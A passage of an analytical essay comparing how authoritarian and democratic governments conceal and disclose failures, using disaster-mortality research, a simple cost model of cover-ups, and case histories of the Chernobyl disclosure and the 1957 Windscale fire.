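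A different objection is that dictators also need accurate information, and know it. In a survey of research on non-democratic governments, Egorov and Sonin argue that censorship harms the ruler too, because restricting the media makes the bureaucracy less efficient. Choosing people for their loyalty to fill jobs that require competence has the same effect. In earlier work with Sergei Guriev, they had argued that a dictator may tolerate fairly free newspapers because they expose lazy or dishonest officials, even though they can also make the dictator look bad. A ruler with plenty of oil money has less to gain from a free press because he can tolerate a poor bureaucracy. The three economists found that oil-rich countries have less free media, especially when they are not democracies. The Soviet Union was the world's largest oil producer in the 1980s, so on this theory it had relatively little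 need for a free press.

Partial press freedom of this kind may not do much to expose reactor faults. A ruler can let journalists criticize a lazy mayor without risk to the regime, but a fault in every reactor of a national type reflects on the ministry that designed it and the leaders who approved it. A dictator would be least willing to allow stories about such a fault, even though these stories would be the most useful to the public.

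At Chernobyl, bad news failed to reach the operators as well as the top. The reactor's designers already knew about the flaw in the control rods, but the operators, who most needed to know, did not. Party inspectors and the secret police can inform a leader, but their information doesn't help a reactor crew unless someone decides to pass it on. A newspaper report would have reached the crew and the minister at the same time.

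### Who can force a repair

Knowing about a fault doesn't help if nobody has to fix it. Nobody outside the Soviet state could make the reactor's designers keep their promise to change the control rods. In a democracy, an opposition politician could have asked about it in parliament, or people living near a plant could have sued.

The objection here is that an authoritarian government can make repairs faster than a democracy once it wants to, because it can shut a plant without a lawsuit from the owner or a fight over the budget. Such a government usually has the power to act but is under too little pressure to use it. A single order from above would have been enough to overrule the Soviet designers. Leaders who had heard about the danger and understood it might well have given that order, so the third step depends partly on the second.

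Courts and legislatures are also less reliable than the argument suggests. The French case against Pierre Pellerin took eleven years and ended without a conviction, and the court victory over the Tellico Dam lasted only until Congress overrode it. People can sue only if they know or suspect that something has harmed them, and a successful cover-up keeps them from suspecting it. Independent courts can force a correction, but only if someone finds the evidence and pays for the lawyers, and the danger may pass before the case ends.

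### Do fewer people die in democracies?

There have been too few reactor accidents to compare regimes statistically, so researchers have studied natural disasters instead. A government has no influence over whether an earthquake happens, so if similar earthquakes kill more people under one kind of regime, there must be a difference in building standards, warnings, rescue or wealth.

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared annual disaster deaths in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Richer nations had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and nations with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

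Quiroz Flores and Smith used a larger sample of 5,157 country-years and compared countries in the same region and year. In the systems with the broadest coalitions, a country with twice the income per person had about 12 percent fewer disaster deaths. In the most autocratic systems, extra income made no reliable difference, which fits the theory that leaders there keep the money for their supporters. The estimated effect of the political system varies with a country's income and population. For a country of ten million people with an income of about $11,000 per person and one disaster in the year, their coefficients imply roughly a sixth fewer deaths under the broadest coalition than under the narrowest. This is a rough calculation for which no margin of error was estimated, and the advantage shrinks as the population grows.

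A gap of a sixth would matter, but democracy may not be the cause. Democracies tend to be richer, and rich countries have better hospitals and stronger buildings. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, notes that researchers have linked lower death tolls to higher income, lower inequality and less corruption as well as to democracy. These often occur together, and each may help cause the others. Statistical controls can only partly separate their effects, particularly if democracy itself reduces corruption.

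One way around this problem is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences such as geography. When Quiroz Flores and Smith did this for 150 countries, the political system no longer had a statistically significant effect. Doubling a country's income still went with 20 to 24 percent fewer deaths, though that result was only weakly significant. They say the political effect lost significance because countries rarely change their political systems, which leaves little to measure. A different statistical procedure gave results like their original ones. They may be right, but the evidence for an effect of democracy then comes mainly from comparing different countries, which could differ in ways nobody has measured.

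The death counts are also a problem. Smirnov and colleagues point out that the standard international database relies on reports from UN agencies, charities, insurers, research institutes and the press, and that casualty figures may vary with a country's regime and wealth for reasons unrelated to the disaster. If closed regimes underreport their dead, they look safer than they are, and the estimates above understate the advantage of democracies. Quiroz Flores and Smith repeated their analysis using only cases with at least one fatal disaster and got essentially the same results. This helps with disasters that a government kept out of the records, but not with those where it reported fifty deaths when there were five hundred.

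We can learn more from natural disasters about how well governments protect people than about how honest they are, because an earthquake is hard to hide and few people think the government caused it. Ahlerup argues that voters may still hold the government responsible for their losses and for the quality of the relief. A state that built and ran a reactor is also responsible for the accident itself, so it has more to hide than after an earthquake. It may also have the only instruments that can measure the radioactive release, which would make the accident easier to hide.

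### When it pays to hide a failure

A simple decision model with invented numbers can illustrate why an official might hide such a failure under either kind of regime.

Suppose an official learns of a failure that the public doesn't know about. Admitting it costs *R*, which might stand for a lost job, a lost election or damages. If the official hides it, there is a probability *q* that someone finds out. Being caught costs *R* plus an extra penalty *P* for the cover-up, and not being caught costs nothing. The expected cost of hiding is therefore q(R + P), and an official who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible will hide the failure when

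q(R + P) < R, which is the same as q < R/(R + P).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If the chance of being caught is below it, the official does better by hiding the failure. The last two columns of the table below show what the official does when that chance is 30 percent.

| Cost of admitting, *R* | Extra penalty, *P* | Threshold | Expected cost of hiding if *q* = 0.3 | Choice if *q* = 0.3 |
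|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | Hide |
| 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 15 | Admit |
| 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 24 | Hide |

In the second row, a heavier penalty for cover-ups makes the official honest. In the third row, the penalty is the same, but admitting the failure harms the official four times as much as before, so the official hides it again. The choice depends on the size of the penalty relative to the harm from admitting, so a country that raises both by the same proportion does not make its officials more honest.

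Democracy probably raises all three quantities. Reporters and opposition politicians look for failures, which raises *q*. Courts and voters can punish a cover-up, which raises *P*. But voters also punish the failure itself, and the 18 percent figure for leaders' risk of losing office suggests that *R* is higher too. An elected leader can therefore have a strong reason to hide an accident, as Harold Macmillan may have had as British prime minister at the time of the Windscale fire. If *R* and *P* rise together, democracy makes officials more honest mainly by raising their chance of being caught. In the third row, an official admits the failure when the chance of exposure is 70 percent, but hides it if a secrecy law in the same democracy cuts that chance to 20 percent.

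A closed regime makes exposure less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make failures easier to admit. If Guriev and Treisman are right, a dictator's *R* may be very high. For officials lower down, *R*, *P* and *q* depend more on their superiors than on the public, as with local officials in China. A plant manager may hide an accident from a minister who would have preferred to know, and the minister, on finding out, may hide it from everyone else.

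In the model, officials care only about themselves. If they also count the harm that silence does to other people, *H*, they hide the failure only when q(R + P) + H is less than *R*. In the first row, a harm of 4 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If *H* is at least as large as *R*, the official always admits the failure. Contaminated milk should make *H* very large in the first few days, if the official understands the danger. The model also leaves out time. An official who expects the truth to come out in thirty years, after retirement, may treat *q* as nearly zero even if exposure is certain in the end.

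Hiding a failure can also make it harder to admit later. Suppose an official who has already hidden one would face the full R + P for confessing late, the same as for being caught. Confessing now means losing R + P for certain, while staying silent means an expected loss of only q(R + P), which is smaller whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. The official therefore has a reason to stay silent each year, unless the authorities offer some leniency to people who come forward late.

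This may be why hidden failures happen again. The Soviet authorities couldn't have warned the crews at every station with the same type of reactor without telling hundreds of people about the accident at Leningrad, and any of them might have talked. In the model, a warning raises *q*. Secrecy helps to explain why the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how their reactor could behave. It doesn't by itself explain why the designers didn't replace the control rods, because they could have done so quietly and given some other reason for the work.

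## How the Soviet Union disclosed Chernobyl

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident at 9 p.m. on 28 April 1986, almost 68 hours after the explosion. That morning, fallout had set off alarms at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, and a common account is that Sweden forced the announcement. Documents that came out after the Soviet Union collapsed make this less certain. They also show how much officials kept secret for years afterwards, under glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness within one-party rule.

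### The first 36 hours

The first news to reach Moscow was wrong. On 26 April the station's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, added that health officials considered it "unnecessary" to evacuate Pripyat. Both reports appear in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

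The Politburo received false radiation figures from its subordinates before it misled anyone else, partly because the plant's instruments were poor. The working radiation meters could show no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour, so the KGB, the Soviet security police, reported a level of up to 1,000. The true level was about ten thousand times higher, according to Edward Geist's *Political Fallout* (2014). But people also falsified the figures. *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), a declassified CIA study, cites testimony from the trial of the plant's managers that they had ordered staff to keep quiet about radiation, and that superiors received lower readings than the real ones.

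Army chemical troops began measuring radiation around Pripyat on the evening of 26 April. Schools and shops had stayed open that day. Health officers at the town's hospital had known of the danger since the first casualties came in and were measuring radiation in the building, but they didn't warn the town. Residents later said the officers had even denied there was an accident. When a Soviet documentary crew asked the chief physician why he had given no warning, he said it was not "my sphere of action".

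Geist, using Ukrainian archives and memoirs, found that the civil defense organization urged the authorities to inform people promptly and evacuate them. The party and the KGB worried more about the threat to their own legitimacy. All three belonged to the state that owned the reactor, so state ownership can't explain why they disagreed. The party made the final decision because the Soviet Union was a one-party state.

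On the afternoon of 27 April, more than 1,100 buses evacuated Pripyat in less than three hours. Residents had less than an hour's notice, and officials told them nothing more for fear of a panic. Two days later, a Politburo group rebuked the head of civil defense because his organization had no clear program of action, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986). The CIA had expected civil defense to lead the response and couldn't explain why it did so little. Part of the reason may be that the party had ignored civil defense officers when they asked for action.

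### What the Politburo decided on 28 April

The full Politburo first discussed the accident on Monday 28 April. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) contains excerpts from the working record, which read almost like a transcript. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, reported one man dead, one missing and 130 people with radiation poisoning. Vadim Medvedev, another party secretary, wrote in his notes, *Politburo, 28 April 1986*, that the information was alarming but scant, and gave a false idea of the accident's scale.

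Gorbachev called for a quick statement, and several members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause panic. He also suggested giving special information to friendly countries that had bought Soviet nuclear equipment, but Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. The members resolved to prepare and publish an announcement.

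The KGB chief, Viktor Chebrikov, also supported issuing a statement. Earlier in the session he had said that the population was calm, but that "only a small circle of people know about the accident". He may have meant that the calm wouldn't last once the news spread, or that there was still time to contain the news.

The CIA heard instead that Gorbachev had wanted to disclose the accident promptly and his colleagues had overruled him. It suspected that his supporters had invented this story to protect him. Nobody in the excerpts opposes issuing a statement, so the CIA's suspicion was reasonable, at least about 28 April. The two days before are less clear. According to another report the CIA received, the Ukrainian party leader, Vladimir Shcherbitsky, contacted Gorbachev within an hour of the explosion, and Gorbachev told him to say nothing.

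### Did Sweden force the announcement?

To answer this, we need to know whether the Politburo met before or after the Swedes began asking questions. The Swedish times come from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986), except for the time of the first alarm, which comes from the Kyiv Post. Moscow was two hours ahead of Stockholm.

| Moscow time | Stockholm time | Event on 28 April |
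|---|---|---|
| Just before 9:00 | Just before 7:00 | The radiation alarm sounds as workers arrive at Forsmark |
| 9:00 | 7:00 | Time of the radiation reading that Dolgikh quoted to the Politburo |
| Unknown, after 9:00 | Unknown, after 7:00 | The Politburo agrees to publish an announcement |
| About 12:00 | About 10:00 | The Swedish radiation institute learns of the alarm |
| About 15:00 | About 13:00 | Swedish defense researchers tell the institute that the air came from the Soviet Union |
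| Afternoon | Afternoon | Soviet officials deny any accident to Swedish diplomats |
| 21:00 | 19:00 | Soviet television reads the announcement |

At first the Forsmark staff thought their own plant was leaking. Defense researchers who monitored nuclear weapons tests then examined an air filter in Stockholm and recognized the products of a reactor accident. Wind records pointed to five possible Soviet power stations, one of them Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe write in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion fell first on Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl was.

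The record of the Politburo session has no starting time, and Dolgikh's reading shows only that it began after nine. The next day's meeting opened at 10:30, according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). If Monday's opened at about the same hour, the members were already discussing a statement before the Swedish institute had heard of the alarm. If they met in the afternoon, they may have known about the Swedish questions. Nobody in the excerpts mentions Sweden, and Dobrynin spoke of foreign detection as something still to come. This makes it somewhat more likely that the Politburo met first, but it doesn't settle the order.

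Soviet officials kept denying the accident until the broadcast. Schmemann reported that day in the New York Times, in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, that a Swedish diplomat had telephoned the state committee for atomic energy, the power ministry and the nuclear safety committee, and that all three told him they had no explanation. The power minister had already flown to Chernobyl. The people who answered the telephone may not have known about the accident, or may have been waiting for an approved text.

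*They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* claims that the Soviet Union gave in only after Sweden threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nothing in the Politburo excerpts supports this. The CIA claimed more cautiously that the announcement came only after angry Swedish demands. This is true of the broadcast, but the decision to make it may have come before the demands.

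Sweden may well have influenced the hour of the announcement without causing the decision to make one. The expectation that some foreign country would find out probably mattered more. Schmemann noted that the Soviet Union had never before officially disclosed a nuclear accident, although Western experts knew of a serious one in the Urals in 1957. At Chernobyl, the leaders knew by Monday that the cloud had reached Vilnius, near the western border. In the earlier decision model, exposure had become almost certain, so hiding the accident no longer made sense even for officials who cared only about themselves. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader who talked about openness, so the cloud does not fully explain the disclosure.

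Soviet officials defended the delay by saying they had released the first reliable information they had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*. Bad information helps explain the silence of 26 April, but it can't explain the roughly 30 hours between the evacuation of Pripyat and the broadcast. By the time the government had evacuated Pripyat, it knew enough to warn neighboring towns.

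### Different versions for different people

The four-sentence announcement said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that the victims were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission. It didn't mention radiation or give advice. The state news agency, TASS, followed it with a dispatch about nuclear accidents in the United States.

On the morning of 29 April, Dolgikh told the leadership that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed". That evening, Soviet television said that the accident had destroyed part of the reactor building, that two people had died and that radiation levels had "stabilized", according to American embassy cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986). The same day, the Politburo's group approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of capitalist countries and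 the leaders of socialist countries.

*Chernobyl at 40* (Cassidy, 2026) quotes Gorbachev proposing to tell the public that the plant was under renovation, "so it doesn't reflect badly on our reactor equipment". The claim had some basis, since the reactor had been shutting down for repairs.

The Soviet Union told foreign governments little more than it told the public. The Swedish ambassador in Moscow submitted a long list of technical questions and had received no answers by 29 April. That day, a Swedish diplomat said the Soviet Union had asked Sweden for help putting out the fire, according to UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986). The Soviet foreign ministry closed Kiev to diplomats and journalists, while the state travel agency told the American embassy that the city wasn't dangerous and that the agency was still taking tourists there.

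The 2.5 million people of Kiev had the least information relative to the danger they faced. Radiation in the city began to rise sharply on 30 April, Geist notes, but the May Day parade went ahead the next day. Valentina Shevchenko, then a senior Ukrainian official, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on it, though she had an obvious interest in saying so. The CIA reported that the buses used to evacuate Pripyat were decontaminated, went back to Kiev for the holiday, and returned on 3 and 4 May to evacuate the town of Chernobyl. It also reported that the KGB took radiation meters away from institutes in the Kiev area for about two weeks, which would have kept scientists there from checking the official account, even in private.

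The Ukrainian health minister gave the republic its first public health warnings on 5 May, nine days after the accident, and people in Belorussia waited longer. On 6 May officials held a press conference in Moscow, and the New York Times headlined its report "Brief and Not to Point". A secret protocol from the same day recorded 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. Two days later the party sent its propagandists a circular saying that "the population is being promptly and fully informed" and instructed them to destroy it after reading.

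Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In his televised address (1986), he called it a misfortune and said that the country had for the first time really faced nuclear energy out of control. He did not mention the earlier explosion in the Urals or the 1975 accident at Leningrad. He also used the speech to extend a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The speech was unusually frank for a Soviet leader, but it came too late to help parents decide whether to give their children milk in the first two weeks after the accident.

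### Milk, cows and thyroid cancer

Sweden protected its milk despite having very little information about the reactor. Its radiation institute recommended keeping cows indoors until tests showed that the grass in their region was safe, and set a limit of 2,000 becquerels of iodine-131 per liter of milk. Dairy milk generally contained about 20 becquerels per liter, and the highest dairy readings were around 200, although one farm sample reached 2,900. It helped that most Swedish dairy cows were still in their winter stalls.

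By the time the Ukrainian health minister spoke on 5 May, more than half of the iodine-131 released on the first day had decayed, and some of the iodine had already reached children's thyroids. Earlier warnings and milk bans would have prevented some of the roughly 5,000 thyroid cancers that the UN committee attributes to radiation, but it is hard to say how many. According to the CIA, local officials did ban milk in parts of Belorussia's Mogilev region, so the failure varied by place.

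A Soviet deputy prosecutor-general later described the doses in the area with the most iodine-131, where 1.5 million people lived, including 160,000 children under seven. About 17 percent of the children and 2 percent of the adults had thyroid doses above 100 rem (about one gray for iodine-131). If the 17 percent refers to the children under seven, about 27,000 of them had such doses. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who published the prosecutor's reply, writes that such a dose guarantees cancer. That is an exaggeration, because even if all 5,000 cancers had occurred among those 27,000 children, more than four in five of the children would not have developed cancer.

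Poland complicates the case against closed regimes. It was also under communist rule, but the CIA contrasted its quick precautions with the Soviet delay. People in Kiev heard that Polish children were getting iodine pills, which keep the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. But East Germany told its citizens that there was "absolutely no danger", as Cassidy found in its secret police files. One-party states therefore didn't all respond the same way. However, neither country had caused the accident, so Polish officials could warn parents about milk without admitting a failure of their own.

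### What glasnost left out

The Soviet press became much freer after May 1986, but only on some subjects. On the first anniversary of the accident, Soviet audiences saw a documentary that showed the ruined reactor and the evasions of local officials. In June 1987 a magazine printed letters accusing officials in Pripyat and Kiev of criminal irresponsibility. The reactor's design and the effects on health were much harder to write about.

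In private, the leaders knew that the operators' actions only partly explained the disaster. According to notes of a Politburo session on 3 July 1986, held by the National Security Archive (1986), the staff caused the accident but the physics of the reactor caused its scale. The notes also include a complaint that the ministries and research centers had escaped all control. The state owned all of them, so ownership had given its leaders little power to find out what they were doing. On 19 July the Politburo told the public that the cause was gross negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986).

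Nine days later, officials drew up a list of 26 subjects to classify, which survives in the University of Maryland Digital Archive as *List of Information Subject to Classification concerning Questions Associated with the Accident* (1986). The first entry is information revealing the "true reasons" for the accident. Others cover the population's exposure, cases of radiation sickness, and food contaminated above the permitted level. A single measurement of soil or water was for official use only, but the same information for a whole region was secret, so a local official could know that one field was contaminated without being allowed to see the data for the region.

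None of the 26 subjects concerns weapons, so the list is an example of regime censorship more than of military secrecy. The censorship also didn't consistently keep the information from foreign governments. In August, Soviet scientists gave experts in Vienna a detailed report that the Soviet public never received. The managers' trial in July 1987 opened to foreign reporters and then continued in secret. The CIA thought this was probably to keep testimony about design flaws from getting out. Grigoriy Medvedev finished his *Chernobyl Notebook* (1989) in May 1987, but the journal *Novy Mir* printed it only in June 1989, in abridged form.

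Some of the most important health decisions stayed secret even longer. On 8 May 1986 the health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure of the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya, who published the protocol in 1992, believes the higher limits explain why hospitals suddenly began to discharge thousands of patients. She may be right, but the protocols she quotes don't establish it. Between 6 and 12 May the number of people in hospital rose from 3,454 to 10,198, while the number with signs of radiation sickness fell from 367 to 345. Many of the others may therefore have been there only for examination.

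Raising a limit in an emergency can be reasonable. Sweden allowed five times its long-term annual limit on radiation doses from food for the first couple of years. But the Swedes published their limits and the reasons for them, so that people could object or take extra care. Soviet citizens didn't know about the change in their limit, or about a secret recommendation to mix contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and spread it around the country in sausages and cans.

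### How the documents came out

Yaroshinskaya had been trying to document the cover-up since 1986. She later won a seat in the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, representing Zhytomyr, a Ukrainian city 86 miles from Chernobyl. Even then, she and her colleagues couldn't get the Politburo group's protocols until after the failed coup of August 1991, when the authorities banned the party and began to transfer its archives.

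In December 1991 she saw workers loading the deputies' archives into cars and decided to copy the protocols before they disappeared. The parliament's copying office refused to copy them. An official told her to ask permission from the organization that had classified them, the Communist Party, which had been banned. She made her copies at the newspaper *Izvestia*, then put a copy of the first protocol back in the safe and kept the original.

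The state owned the power stations throughout these years, so a change of ownership can't explain why the public learned more in 1989 than in 1986, or more again in 1992. The political system did change, first with a freer press, then competitive elections and finally the party's fall. Partial openness already had some effect on nuclear policy. About 60 members of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences signed a petition against two more reactors at Chernobyl, and Moscow shelved them, possibly in response. The comparison is harder to interpret because the economy and the union were breaking down at the same time, and officials who no longer feared the party had less reason to keep its secrets.

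State ownership still mattered, because a state that owns the newspapers and copying machines as well as the reactors can hide an accident far more easily than one that owns only the reactors. Yaroshinskaya had trouble finding a photocopier because ordinary Soviet citizens, and even members of parliament, had no access to one. Russia has also kept many of the remaining records closed. In 2019 almost all the working copies of Politburo sessions were still secret, and the few published excerpts from 28 April 1986 don't show when the meeting began.

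## The Windscale fire: partial concealment by an elected government

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, and released radioactive iodine over dairy farms. The British state owned the reactor and used it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, so there was state ownership and military secrecy, as in the Soviet Union, but Britain was a democracy. Within days, newspapers reported the fire and a ban on local milk, but the government kept the full report secret until 1988.

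### How the fire started

The two reactors at Windscale, known as piles, were large blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Uranium fuel in aluminium cans lay in channels through the graphite. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and out through a 120-metre chimney. Air cooling avoided the danger of a reactor losing its cooling water, but the air could feed a fire and carry radioactive material up the chimney.

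Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place. The displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner, and if too much builds up, it can be released in a sudden burst of heat. Batten writes in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* that Wigner himself had warned of the danger on a visit to Britain. Every nine months to a year, the operators shut off the cooling air and heated the graphite so that the atoms returned to their places and released the energy gradually.

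On 7 October the operators began one of these releases in Pile 1. Parts of the graphite kept their energy, so the operators heated it again. According to Batten, the second heating went faster than expected and burst a can of fuel, and the exposed uranium caught fire in the cooling air. By 10 October about 150 channels were burning, according to the National Radiological Protection Board's *Radiological Consequences of the 1957 Windscale Fire* (1997). Staff turned water on the reactor at 8:55 the next morning and put the fire out that day.

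The operators had no reliable way to see the trouble developing. Viscount Stonehaven, who had studied the government's published account, told the House of Lords that the scanning gear needed a flow of air and so couldn't work during a release (Hansard, 1957). It had also jammed. The operators had to rely on thermocouples, electrical thermometers inside the core, but these were placed to suit the original pattern of heat. Managers had since changed that pattern by loading different fuel to make tritium for Britain's hydrogen bomb. Technical staff had warned that the new fuel loads were dangerous. The rush to build the bomb may therefore have contributed to the fire as well as to the secrecy afterwards.

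The filters on the chimneys trapped much of the radioactive material in the fire. During construction, a physicist, Terence Price, had worried that broken fuel might burn and escape up the chimneys. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the Harwell research laboratory, agreed that the piles needed filters, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The chimneys were already so far advanced that builders had to put the filters at the top, and the project's engineering office called them "Cockcroft's follies". This state-owned weapons project paid for an expensive safeguard only because a senior scientist overrode the people who thought it a waste.

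### The Atomic Energy Authority investigates itself

The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state corporation created in 1954, ran Windscale. On 15 October it appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb. The committee interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, according to the abstract of *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017), which reprints the report in full.

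The public learned the main findings on 8 November from a White Paper, a government document presented to Parliament. Penney's committee had written a less technical version of its report for the White Paper. There the Authority also gave its own explanation, blaming the accident partly on inadequate instruments and partly on "faults of judgment" by the operating staff, which it attributed to weaknesses of organization. In film distributed by Reuters (1957), Penney told an interviewer that both people and equipment had failed.

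These were serious admissions, but the Authority had investigated itself. Penney and one other member of the inquiry worked for it, and the remaining two were on its panel of engineering consultants. None belonged to the industrial group that ran Windscale, which gave the inquiry some independence. Hansard records that on 29 October the Labour politician George Brown asked for a further inquiry under someone less closely concerned with the work and its security. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, promised to consider it.

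When another MP asked for an independent committee on 8 November, Macmillan admitted, according to Hansard, that "all the people who really are the experts" worked for the Authority in one way or another. This is evidence against state ownership, at least where the state has a monopoly. If private companies had also been building reactors, Parliament might have found experts elsewhere. But secrecy laws would still have limited what those experts could know about a plutonium reactor. On public health, where outside expertise did exist, the Medical Research Council set up a separate committee to review the Authority's measures.

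The Authority had no insurer to satisfy either. In 1956 a minister told Parliament that it provided almost all the Authority's money and that the Authority followed the government's practice and did not insure its plants, as Batten recounts. An insurer with its own money at risk might have asked about the thermocouples. However, British insurers did not announce that they could cover reactors until April 1957, six months before the fire.

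### What the public learned, and when

Shortly after midnight on 11 October, the Chief Constable of Cumberland, the surrounding county, learned that there might be an emergency. Managers told workers at the site to stay indoors and wear face masks, but did not warn nearby residents directly. Frank Anderson, the local MP, later complained that the public had waited almost 24 hours for information.

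Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* claims that the authorities quietly destroyed contaminated milk and that the cover-up left many residents unaware of the fire. This account may be true of the first hours, but it is hard to believe for the weeks that followed. *The Times* reported on 14 October that farms near Windscale had stopped supplying milk, though it called the fire a "mishap" and repeated the official view that radiation levels outside were not dangerous.

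| Information | When it became public |
|---|---|
| The fire and the milk ban | Within days |
| The failings of instruments, staff and organization, in outline | 8 November 1957 |
| The release of polonium | 1958, in scientific papers |
| The full Penney report | January 1988 |
| A limited number of other records | Still closed in January 1988 |

The release of polonium-210, a radioactive metal that is dangerous to the lungs, was public information that few people noticed. Asked in 1988 when officials had first mentioned it, a minister named two papers that Authority employees had published in 1958, one in the journal *Nature* and the other for a United Nations conference, according to Hansard (1988). Yet the National Radiological Protection Board had to re-examine its first major assessment of the fire in 1983, after press reports about the polonium. Hansard (1988) also records a minister's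 statement that the national average dose from polonium was equal to about a week of natural background radiation. Local adults received about a year's worth. Both doses were small, but the national average understated the exposure of people living near the piles.

The government worked much harder to hide Penney's report. Macmillan had it rewritten for publication after members of the Authority raised concerns about its findings, and officials tried hard to recover every copy in circulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. The report became public under a rule that opened most government records after thirty years. Some papers on the fire stayed closed, and Hansard shows that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister in 1988, refused to list them.

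### Why Macmillan withheld the report

Macmillan wrote in the White Paper that the report described the design and operation of a defence installation for readers who already understood it, and that publishing it was not in the national interest. The reactor made plutonium for bombs and no doubt had features worth keeping secret, but later evidence points to other motives for withholding the report.

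The Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, said in 1988 that the guidance had come from "a high political level" and was mainly about how the Americans would see the accident. Richard Wakeford, who edited the journal that reprinted the report, gives the same explanation in Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Britain was negotiating to resume nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the failings Penney had identified might have discouraged the Americans. The two countries resumed cooperation in 1958.

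It is odd, then, that members of an American atomic energy team received information from the original inquiry. Macmillan may have worried less about American experts than about American politicians. An American law of 1946 had ended cooperation, and Congress would have to change that law to restore it fully. A published report full of British failings would have given opponents of the change something to quote. Whatever the explanation, the government trusted foreign officials with findings it withheld from British citizens, so it can't have classified the report only to protect military secrets from other countries.

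Macmillan also wanted to protect the Authority. On 29 October, when the opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, pressed him to publish, he replied that he was also interested in preserving the "unique reputation" of Britain's nuclear scientists. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a radio report from that January, attributes the rewriting to warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. Baker played down the fear of public opinion, but he represented the Authority and so had a reason to. The two motives are compatible, because an embarrassing report could have hurt Britain's standing at home and in Washington.

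In terms of the earlier decision model, admitting the full findings would have lost Macmillan votes and might have lost him an agreement that mattered to British defence. The secrecy laws also made the concealment unlikely to be exposed while he was in office.

### How accurate was his statement to Parliament?

Macmillan told the House of Commons on 8 November that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information". The White Paper he presented that day contradicted this by announcing that he would not publish the report. But he withheld it openly, and members of Parliament knew that a fuller document existed.

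He called the release of energy from the graphite a routine maintenance operation, which was accurate but played down the role of bad management in causing the fire. He also credited the lack of harm partly to the general effectiveness of the safeguards built into the piles. The filters had been effective, but the Authority had admitted that the instruments had not.

His claim that there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone was true, but it meant little four weeks after the fire, because radiation-induced cancers take years to appear. Four days later, according to Hansard, he told Anderson that nobody had directly warned the public because radioactivity "in the air or on the ground" had never approached a dangerous level. He didn't mention milk, which was the main danger and the reason for the ban.

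His assurance about civil power stations was more reasonable. Stonehaven explained that the new stations circulated carbon dioxide in a closed circuit. Carbon dioxide doesn't feed a fire as air does, and the gas didn't go up a chimney.

Macmillan misled Parliament mostly by omission and emphasis, and members would have struggled to notice. Stonehaven saw no "whitewashing" in the White Paper, and Hansard records another peer calling it very frank, but neither could compare it with the original report. Gaitskell had asked for the report in October, but after Macmillan's statement he asked only whether the next set of reports would be public.

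According to Hansard, a minister, Michael Spicer, claimed in 1988 that the newly opened records contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire. He was probably right about the broad causes, which the White Paper had given. But Macmillan would have had little reason to order a rewrite, and officials little reason to recall the copies, if the original had been no more damaging than the White Paper. The government seems to have hidden the details of the failings more than their existence.

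### The milk ban

Monitoring teams tested grass and milk as soon as the release was over. The authorities banned the distribution of milk with more than 3,700 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre, a limit intended to keep a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024, *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*). The ban eventually covered about 500 square kilometres and lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected area. Farmers and dairies poured about three million litres down drains, and the Authority paid compensation for the milk.

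The milk ban roughly halved the collective thyroid dose (the sum of everyone's individual doses) in the part of present-day Cumbria within 50 km of the site, which should have prevented about half the resulting cancers. But this estimate assumes that nobody drank banned milk, and some children evidently did. The authorities tested 29 local children. Most had doses of a few tens of milligray, but one had 160. Untested children could have received up to 360 milligray. Later safety standards would have required a ban over a larger area.

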